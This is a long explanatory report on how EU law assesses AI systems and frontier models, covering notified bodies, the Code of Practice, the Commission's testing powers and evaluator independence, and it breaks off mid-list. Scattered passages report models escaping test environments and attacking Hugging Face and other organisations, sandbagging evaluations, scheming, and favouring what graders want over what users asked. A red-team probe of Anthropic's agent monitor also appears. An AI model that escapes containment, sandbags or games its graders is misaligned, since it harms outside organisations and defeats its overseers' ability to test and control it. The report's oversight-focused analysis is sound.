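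Neither test depends on how capable the system is. The same language model could be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank job applicants but not when the employer uses it to write the job advertisement.

Providers make the first decision about whether their systems are high-risk, and they have a financial stake in it because a system outside the category is cheaper to sell. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system used in an Annex III area is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people are never exempt. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July, kept this duty but reduced the information required in the database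 entry. National authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

The Omnibus also redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. A system that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would be dangerous.

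### Who does the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43 determines who checks this.

The EU AI Act lets providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except biometric systems, assess their own systems before sale, with no outside review. Annex VI sets out the procedure, which is called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product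 meets its rules.

Providers of biometric systems can use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can adopt common specifications when suitable standards are missing. A provider that follows either is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. It can still choose assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment. A provider must use a notified body if neither standards nor specifications exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. Where the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

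Annex VII sets out what the notified body does:

1. The provider applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another.
2. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant and necessary.
4. If the evidence is too thin, it can ask for more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to carry out adequate ones itself.
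5. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses with reasons, and later carries out periodic audits.

Assessment by a notified body goes much further than internal control, but it still starts from the provider's own tests. A notified body that finds no problem with those tests doesn't have to run its own, so it also has to notice when a provider has chosen favourable test conditions.

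For AI in products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The procedure doesn't always require an outside assessor. EU toy-safety law, for example, lets manufacturers that fully apply the relevant standards assess their own toys. The Parliament and Council confirmed that adding a high-risk AI system doesn't remove this option, as long as the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

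| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that protects a power grid | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Face search, standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Face search for a private buyer, standards missing or partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
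| Face search for the police, standards missing or partly applied | A public authority acting as the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that reads scans, in a medical device that needs a notified body | The notified body for the device | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in a toy, all relevant standards applied | The manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |

### A power grid

An AI system that monitors an electricity network and disconnects lines to stop an overload from spreading is high-risk, because Annex III of the AI Act covers safety components in the supply of electricity. Its provider assesses it through internal control and then registers it with a national authority. Other EU laws may require checks on the grid's cybersecurity, but the AI Act doesn't require any outsider to test whether the system disconnects the right lines.

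A system that runs the grid day to day is harder to classify. If it only reduces energy losses, its provider could call it an efficiency tool. But its failure might cut off power to a hospital, which should make it a safety component under the new definition. The original Act's preamble suggests otherwise, because it describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A provider could argue that its control system isn't a safety component because the grid can't function without it. Accepting that argument would be perverse, since the most important system would then face the fewest rules.

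If a high-risk system seriously and irreversibly disrupts the electricity supply, the provider has to report it within two days of finding out, so the report comes only after the damage has been done.

### A face search

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the phone only checks that you are who you claim to be. The Act mostly bans the police from using remote biometric identification live in public places, but treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk.

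A company that sells software for searching recorded footage can assess it alone if harmonised standards cover every requirement and the company has applied them in full. If it leaves out part of a standard, perhaps because it thinks its own method of measuring accuracy is better, a notified body must assess the software. Until such standards or common specifications exist, every company selling this kind of software needs a notified body. The law will therefore require less outside assessment once standards are available.

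According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider can normally choose any notified body. But the relevant market surveillance authority must assess systems for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions. For the police, this will usually be the data protection authority, which doesn't depend on the provider for business but may know less about testing software than a commercial laboratory. Even a police system doesn't need outside assessment if the provider has fully applied the standards and opts for internal control.

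The Parliament and Council added another exception for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission delegates the work to a notified body. This could apply to a developer that turned its own model into an emotion-recognition product. The provider pays the notified body directly, but applies to the Commission instead of to a notified body of its choice. The exception doesn't cover AI for critical infrastructure or, in most cases, AI in regulated products.

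### A medical scanner

Software that helps doctors diagnose disease from scans generally needs assessment by a notified body under EU medical device law, whether or not it uses AI. If the software uses AI, the same notified body will also check the AI Act's requirements in a single assessment. The Omnibus makes the quality management system part of that assessment. Annex VII also lets the notified body see the training data, order further tests and, as a last resort, examine the model.

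In the hospital example, medical device law already requires the software to be safe and to perform as the manufacturer claims. The AI Act also requires, for instance, that the training data be suitable for the patients on whom doctors will use the software.

This arrangement may not last, because the Commission proposed a reform of medical device law in December 2025. The reform isn't law yet, but the European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) had warned in September that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. After the vote, TÜV-Verband said that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association represents German testing companies, which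 would lose business if manufacturers needed fewer assessments.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Each member state names a notifying authority, which assesses and monitors the organisations that want to become notified bodies. The authority can't sell assessments or consultancy itself, and the officials who decide on an application can't be the ones who assessed it.

An applicant lists the kinds of AI it wants to assess and adds an accreditation certificate if it has one. Accredited applicants still need to be designated, but the process is faster for them. The notifying authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which then have two weeks to object if the application included a certificate and two months if it relied on other evidence.

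The Omnibus introduced codes that define the scope of each notified body's designation. One set covers the kind of product, another covers biometric uses, and a third covers the technology. For example, a notified body with the codes for remote biometric identification and for machine learning on images and video would need another code to assess a system based on generative AI. A separate code covers emerging technologies such as AI agents.

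Article 31 lists what a notified body must do to stay independent and competent:

- It must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system.
- Its managers and assessors can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that are.
- It can't do anything that might conflict with its independence of judgement, and the article singles out consultancy.
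- Its staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the authorities.
- It needs enough permanent expertise of its own to judge work that it gives to subcontractors.

The rule on competitors fills a gap in AEF-1, but other gaps remain. Article 31 has no cooling-off period, so an assessor could leave a provider and assess its system soon afterwards. Someone in Andy's position would probably breach the general duty of independence, but no specific rule covers job offers. The provider also usually chooses and pays its notified body.

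A notified body that breaks the rules can lose all or part of its designation, and faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a notified body's competence, and can withdraw the designation if the member state doesn't act. Notified bodies also have to tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn, which makes it harder for a provider to keep applying to different bodies until one issues a certificate.

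When a notified body loses its designation, any certificates it shouldn't have issued must be withdrawn. Its other certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems are safe and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

### Certificates, changes and checks after sale

A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and one for AI in a product up to five. A provider might update the software every week, so the Act also requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". This means a change in the system's intended purpose, or a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements.

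For example, the maker of the face search could state at the start that it will retrain the system every month on new images, within set limits. Those updates wouldn't need a new assessment. Replacing the underlying model probably would, because its accuracy and errors would change in ways that nobody had assessed. Under internal control, the provider also decides whether a change is substantial. A provider with a certificate has to tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, so the notified body can disagree with the provider's judgement.

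Customers can become providers too. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, including the assessment. Under the Omnibus, the original provider then has to help with documents, known faults and access for testing. It doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its AI system into a high-risk one. The developer of a general chatbot could therefore avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms, and an employer that used the chatbot to rank job applicants would have to do the assessment without the developer's help.

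Market surveillance authorities check systems after they go on sale. They can demand the documentation and the data used for training and testing, and get the source code if other methods have failed. They can order a provider to fix or withdraw a system, and overrule a provider that wrongly decided its system wasn't high-risk. For systems that providers have assessed themselves, this is the only outside check the Act guarantees, and it depends on an authority having the staff and a reason to investigate.

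### What the Omnibus postponed

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament approved a delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Article 43 was not postponed, but it has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

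Some systems will stay exempt for longer, because the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. The Parliament and Council explain that selling a single unit exempts all later units of the same design. If the maker of the face search sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private buyers without any assessment. This rewards companies for launching early and for leaving a flawed design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

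The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to products in that section. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, it must also specify which of the Act's duties it will limit for products whose sector-specific laws already protect people equally well.

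### Standards and assessors are late

The Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. Standards were late, and so were the national authorities that designate notified bodies. These problems reinforce each other because biometrics providers need a notified body when there are no standards, and only a working national authority can designate one.

Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law only in July 2026, and TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* called for capable authorities to be set up quickly. DEKRA and BSI already have accreditation for biometric AI, which gives them a head start on designation.

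The Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies for regulated products, such as medical devices, assess AI under their existing designation if their national authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus came into force. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts only until then, but the rules for medical AI begin more than six months later. A notified body that applies close to the deadline could therefore still be waiting for its designation when manufacturers need it.

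Standards also create a conflict of interest, because people from industry sit on the committees that write them, and fully applying a standard can free a biometrics provider from outside assessment. A provider's employee on such a committee could gain from a vague standard that is easy to meet. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudsman had asked the Commission to make this process more transparent. Publishing the committee members' names and employers would let outsiders see who wrote the standards, but it wouldn't by itself prevent weak ones.

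### Should providers assess themselves?

The Act's preamble justifies limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have long experience with product safety but little with AI that ranks job applicants or decides on benefits. Providers also know their systems better than anyone and can quickly repeat a self-assessment after an update. If notified bodies are scarce, requiring them to assess every system could keep useful products off the market for months. An assessor without the right skills could also give false reassurance.

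The argument against self-assessment is that the provider has a stake in the result, and some of the Act's requirements leave a lot to the provider's judgement. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Even an honest provider that has spent two years on a system may be too ready to judge its accuracy appropriate.

Fines are supposed to counteract this, but they work only if authorities find the faults. Suppose a provider knows that proper tests of its hiring system would delay the launch and cost it €2 million in sales. If skipping the tests carries a 5% chance of a €15 million fine, the expected fine is €750,000. The chance would have to be above about 13% for the expected fine to exceed the lost sales. The risk of a recall, lawsuits and a damaged reputation would add to the deterrent, but none of these has much effect on a provider that believes its system is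 sound.

Outside assessment has also failed. In the best-known case, a notified body certified the maker of defective breast implants. A notified body that reads documents and accepts the provider's tests may increase the cost of assessment while adding little else to internal control.

Neither approach has begun under the AI Act, so no one can yet measure which works better. But the line between biometrics and everything else is hard to justify by the size of the risk, because a power grid failure could hurt far more people than a mistaken face match. A better reason to leave grid systems to their providers is that a grid operator has engineers, a strong interest in avoiding blackouts, and enough bargaining power to insist on tests before it buys. A rejected job applicant has none of these, and the employer who bought the hiring system may never learn that it rejected good candidates. Outside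 assessment would therefore probably add more for hiring systems than for grid systems.

The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law. It first has to consider how well internal control reduces the risks and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It could get some of the evidence it needs by asking market surveillance authorities to check a random sample of self-assessed systems and publish how many failed. If authorities investigated only after complaints, they would mostly find faults that somebody had already noticed.

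### What a CE mark tells a buyer

A conformity assessment under the Act determines only whether a system meets the requirements for its intended purpose, not how capable it is. Two scan-reading systems could both pass even if one found 95% of tumours and the other 88%, provided both figures were appropriate for the stated use. The Act does require providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, so buyers have reason to read those as well as look for the CE mark.

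Even at the declared accuracy, the number of errors depends on how the buyer uses the system. If a face search wrongly matches one face in 10,000, a search of footage with 2,000 faces will produce a false match about one time in five. A search of footage with a million faces will produce about 100 false matches. An investigator could check the result of the smaller search in minutes but might spend days on the larger one.

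The assessor also doesn't search for the most a system can do. A notified body would check that a hiring system ranks applicants accurately and without unlawful discrimination, but not whether the language model inside it could break into the employer's network. The legislators who wanted to know whether a model can finish a week-long programming project wouldn't find out from a CE mark, because writing software isn't one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

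## How does EU law check the most capable general-purpose models?

The AI Act deals with capabilities such as hacking in a separate chapter, which applies to the model rather than the products companies build on it. No notified body examines the model, and its provider doesn't need a certificate before releasing it. Providers have to test their own models, and many of the largest providers have signed a voluntary code that calls for outside evaluators. The European Commission can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied.

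The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The final law regulates these models by their capabilities. The procedure for high-risk systems would fit them badly, because a notified body checks a system against its intended purpose, and a model that drafts letters for one customer and searches code for weaknesses for another has no single purpose.

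The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The 2024 text of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission says only a few providers have such models.

### What the Act and the Code require

Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't require outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing.

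The rule on outsiders comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted its safety and security chapter call the code "a way of complying" with the duties on systemic risk. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, but can show that they do in another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that hadn't signed. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other providers more requests for information.

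Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, summarises the two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is about as safe as one that has already met the Code's requirements, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

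Both exceptions give the provider some leeway. It has to show that the two models are similarly safe, partly by comparing their benchmark scores. Small benchmarks have wide margins of error, which makes it easier to argue that nothing important has changed. A provider's terms can also deter evaluators, as Anthropic's storage of test questions deterred the ARC Prize Foundation. Offering unacceptable terms and then reporting that no evaluator was willing shouldn't count as a reasonable effort.

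The evaluators need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The provider must give them adequate access. The institute's examples of this access include the model's written reasoning, its activations (the numbers it computes internally) and versions with the fewest safeguards.

### How much access is "appropriate"?

The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels that they believe match these meanings.

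| Level | What the evaluator gets | Meaning in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers, sometimes its written reasoning, and minimal information about it | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Some of the model's internal workings and substantial information | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
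| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to its internal workings, the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The difference between AL1 and AL2 can be large even for a simple question. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of choosing the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question about growing a virus. An AL1 evaluator who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98⁵⁰). An AL2 evaluator can look up the probability the model assigns to each answer, and finds the 2% on the first try. These probabilities help less for long tasks, such as breaking into a network, because there are too many possible routes to look up.

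Deeper access creates risks and extra work. Evaluators who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size, which the provider may want to keep secret. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a real attack. Providers also need staff to supervise evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think that technical controls, contracts and on-site document rooms can handle most of these problems, as they do in other industries.

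Evaluators need time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days before release. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with five days and full access to a model's internal workings may learn less than one with a month and access only to its answers, because getting the test to run can take most of the first week.

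The Future of Life Institute seems to expect providers to give more access than AL1. Its examples of adequate access include gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Evaluators get gradients only at AL3. The two readings are compatible if the Code's examples are options rather than requirements, but then the provider largely decides how deeply evaluators can test the model.

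### Scoring the evaluators

On 15 July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office presented a proposal for judging whether the evaluators that providers hire are good enough, by scoring their qualifications and independence. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risk, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

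Experts from 19 organisations attended. They were mostly positive but raised questions and concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Office has replied in writing, and says its views may change as the field develops. It chose the participants partly for their experience of testing models, so it may later score some of the organisations that helped to shape the system. AEF-1 has the same weakness, because evaluators wrote it for themselves, but in the Office's system a public authority makes the final decision.

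If the Office averages the scores, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence does as well as one with 6 for both. A minimum score for independence would prevent skill from making up for a financial tie.

Even then, the provider could choose among the evaluators that pass. Suppose four get full marks but prefer different harnesses and time limits, and would put a model's success rate on hacking tasks at 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. A provider that has read their earlier reports could hire the one likely to report 30%, although the four would average 45%. None of the evaluators would have done anything wrong, so no score for independence would reveal the problem. The Code and the scores can probably keep out evaluators with obvious ties to a provider, but they can't secure independence while the provider chooses who tests its model and evaluators know it will choose again for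 the next one.

The Office is also considering closer forms of evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November announces an online workshop on embedded assessment in January 2027. Its questions include when a provider may redact or delay a report, whether evaluators should have to wait before taking jobs with the provider, and whether a regulator should grade them publicly. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) mentions that Hungary has gone further and proposed putting the EU's own safety teams inside the companies.

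### The Commission's own tests

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when the documents it demanded from the provider don't show whether the provider is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which came into force on 10 August 2026.

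| | Evaluation under the Code | Evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The provider | The Commission |
| Access | Whatever is "appropriate" | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to the provider's own employees' access or beyond |
| If the provider doesn't want it | It can decline to sign the Code and show compliance another way | It risks a fine |
| The provider's influence over the choice | It makes the choice | It can object, with reasons |

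The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the computers it runs on. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests. Otherwise, the provider could see which questions the Commission asked and adjust the model before the next round. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, gives an example of why access matters. It cites METR's statement that its test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance by the model, and argues that nobody could have detected this without access to the model's internal reasoning.

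The Commission's power to test models could improve providers' evaluations even when the Commission doesn't repeat them. A provider that hires the most lenient of four evaluators risks the Commission sending its own experts, with better access, and getting a higher figure for the model's capabilities. That gives the provider some reason to choose an evaluator whose results the Commission's experts would be likely to confirm. Those experts can also decide when they have tested enough. Martino Lena points out that providers currently make such decisions by their own criteria and don't have to disclose that they have made them.

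Providers' fear of a second test depends on the Commission's capacity to run one. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing these models was small and that there were even fewer qualified independent evaluators. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission has since been hiring, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

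The experts the Commission appoints can also have conflicts of interest. When it assesses their independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk criticised the draft rule as weaker than those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency looks at experts' jobs in the drug industry over the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks about interests over the past five. Uuk also criticised the draft for not requiring experts to declare their interests, but the final version does require this.

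Because so few people are qualified, however, Uuk proposed phasing in the strict rules. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from providers if they cut all current ties. After that, anyone with a conflict in the previous 12 months would be excluded. In both periods, experts would have to wait a year before joining a provider. The final rules on experts contain no such wait, so an expert could test a model and join its provider the next week.

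If the Commission accuses a provider of breaking the rules, the provider can hire outside lawyers and technical experts to read confidential documents in the case file. The regulation is stricter about these people than about the Commission's own experts. If one of them joins that provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, they must promptly tell the Commission. This protects other companies' secrets, but a similar duty for the Commission's experts would help outsiders judge those experts' findings.

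Uuk's other main complaint was that the draft didn't require the Commission to publish even a summary of its test results. The final regulation's chapter on evaluations doesn't require this either. Legislators who want to know what a model can do might therefore have to rely on its provider's figures, even after public experts have tested it.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission can appoint experts from the AI Act's scientific panel, which also advises the AI Office and warns it about systemic risks. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the Commission planned for 60 members serving renewable two-year terms. While they serve, members can't work for or have a contract with any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model.

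Applicants also declare jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research support from the previous five years, along with current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it selects. A professor whose laboratory received free computing from a developer would have to declare it, though AI researchers often don't have to declare such support elsewhere. Past ties don't automatically exclude anyone, so the panel can include people who have worked on frontier models.

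The form also covers the interests of close family, defined as spouses, children and parents. If Andy, the evaluator in Bak-Coleman's story, applied, his father's investment in the company would count. His sister isn't close family under that definition, so her shares would be covered only by the more general instruction to declare anything that people might reasonably think compromises his independence.

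The scientific panel's members took up their posts in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they have already contributed questions to the AI Office's first inquiry into model providers, and that they met in Brussels on 23 November to plan work on evaluations and several kinds of risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine providers only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. The Commission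 can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings. This is the closest the regime comes to a check before release, but it depends on the Commission stepping in, unlike a certificate that a product must have before it can go on sale.

The first test of these powers concerns incidents during the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

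*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings, a quick fine is unlikely. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

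Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems stronger for a model that the company later sold, since Article 55 requires the provider to assess its risks and much of that work has to happen before release. It is weaker for an experimental model that never reached a customer. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the Commission could examine a model in detail once it was on sale but might have no power over the earlier months, when the provider's staff were running it with fewer safeguards.

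## Who evaluates frontier models now, and how independent are they?

The EU's code lets providers choose their outside evaluators, and there aren't many to choose from. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers about testing before release, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs. METR and Apollo Research are also among the four organisations that OpenAI agreed to let inside the company in November 2026.

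### The main evaluators

METR, the non-profit behind the trials on programmers' productivity, relies on donations and on free tokens from AI developers. METR says it also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which is working out how to score evaluators and may later have to judge METR.

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or resist control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier projects with OpenAI, including a test of OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. An evaluator that has helped a company develop its methods may later find it awkward to report that those methods don't work. But some of the joint research was unflattering. One project found that as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to want over what users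 had asked for.

SecureBio specialises in biological risks. OpenAI has used its test of virology knowledge, and Anthropic names SecureBio as a current evaluator. Few organisations could replace it, which should give it some bargaining power, but it also has few frontier developers to work with.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms on which outside assessors test its models before release. OpenAI offered to compensate all of them with money or free use of its models, and some declined. The compensation never depended on the results. Assessors signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Its sample contract also treated an assessor's findings about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, so an assessor who found something dangerous in a model that OpenAI then decided not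 to release would have needed written permission to tell anyone.

| Evaluator | Money | Access | Publication | Ties and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus free tokens from developers | Tests before release, and now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on the agreement | Friends at developers, need for future access |
| Apollo Research | Eligible for OpenAI's payments to assessors | Tests before release, and now work inside OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions | Joint research with OpenAI |
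| SecureBio | Eligible for OpenAI's payments to assessors | Includes models without their usual safeguards | OpenAI's 2025 terms required its approval | Works for developers it may need again |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Tests before release | Publishes some results itself, and others appear in system cards | A government that wants AI investment |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Tests before release | Publishes some results itself | A government that promotes American AI |

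### Governments have stakes too

A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, but its government may want their investment or their help with public services. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A minister who hopes a company will build offices in Britain may not welcome a report that the company's model is dangerous, even if nobody tells the institute's staff what to write.

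The American institute has a more explicit commercial role. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation as well as test models. That September, the institute reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. This may well have been true, but the institute belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business, so its criticisms of American models deserve more weight than its criticisms of Chinese ones.

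National interest can also raise estimates of AI capabilities. Security officials may get larger budgets if AI looks threatening, and ministers may want to boast about a domestic model. Joint tests by two governments help if their interests differ. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, but both governments wanted good relations with the two companies.

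### From short tests to working inside the companies

Before 2026, most outside evaluators tested a model over the internet shortly before its release. OpenAI sometimes gave more access, providing assessors with early versions of o3 and letting some GPT-5 testers read the model's reasoning. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its safety experiments because few of them had the equipment to repeat the work. OpenAI changed the experiments in response, and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

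METR (2025) took another step towards closer scrutiny by reviewing Anthropic's argument, made the same year, that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR used both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument, along with other material from the company.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of the finished model aren't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by sending the model questions. Apollo Research would gain work from embedded assessment, but the Hugging Face attack is good evidence for its argument, because even a perfect test of the final model would have come too late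 to prevent it.

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the 26-page report, while only some METR staff received a redacted copy. METR published more detailed findings in May.

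The second was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Although they worked on site, they had less access than an employee would need for the same task.

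### The September commitments

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to ongoing embedded assessment, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is weaker because it doesn't specify what access they would get.

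On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which sets five minimum conditions for embedded assessment:

1. Evaluators are independent, control their own reports, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.
2. Each company uses several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
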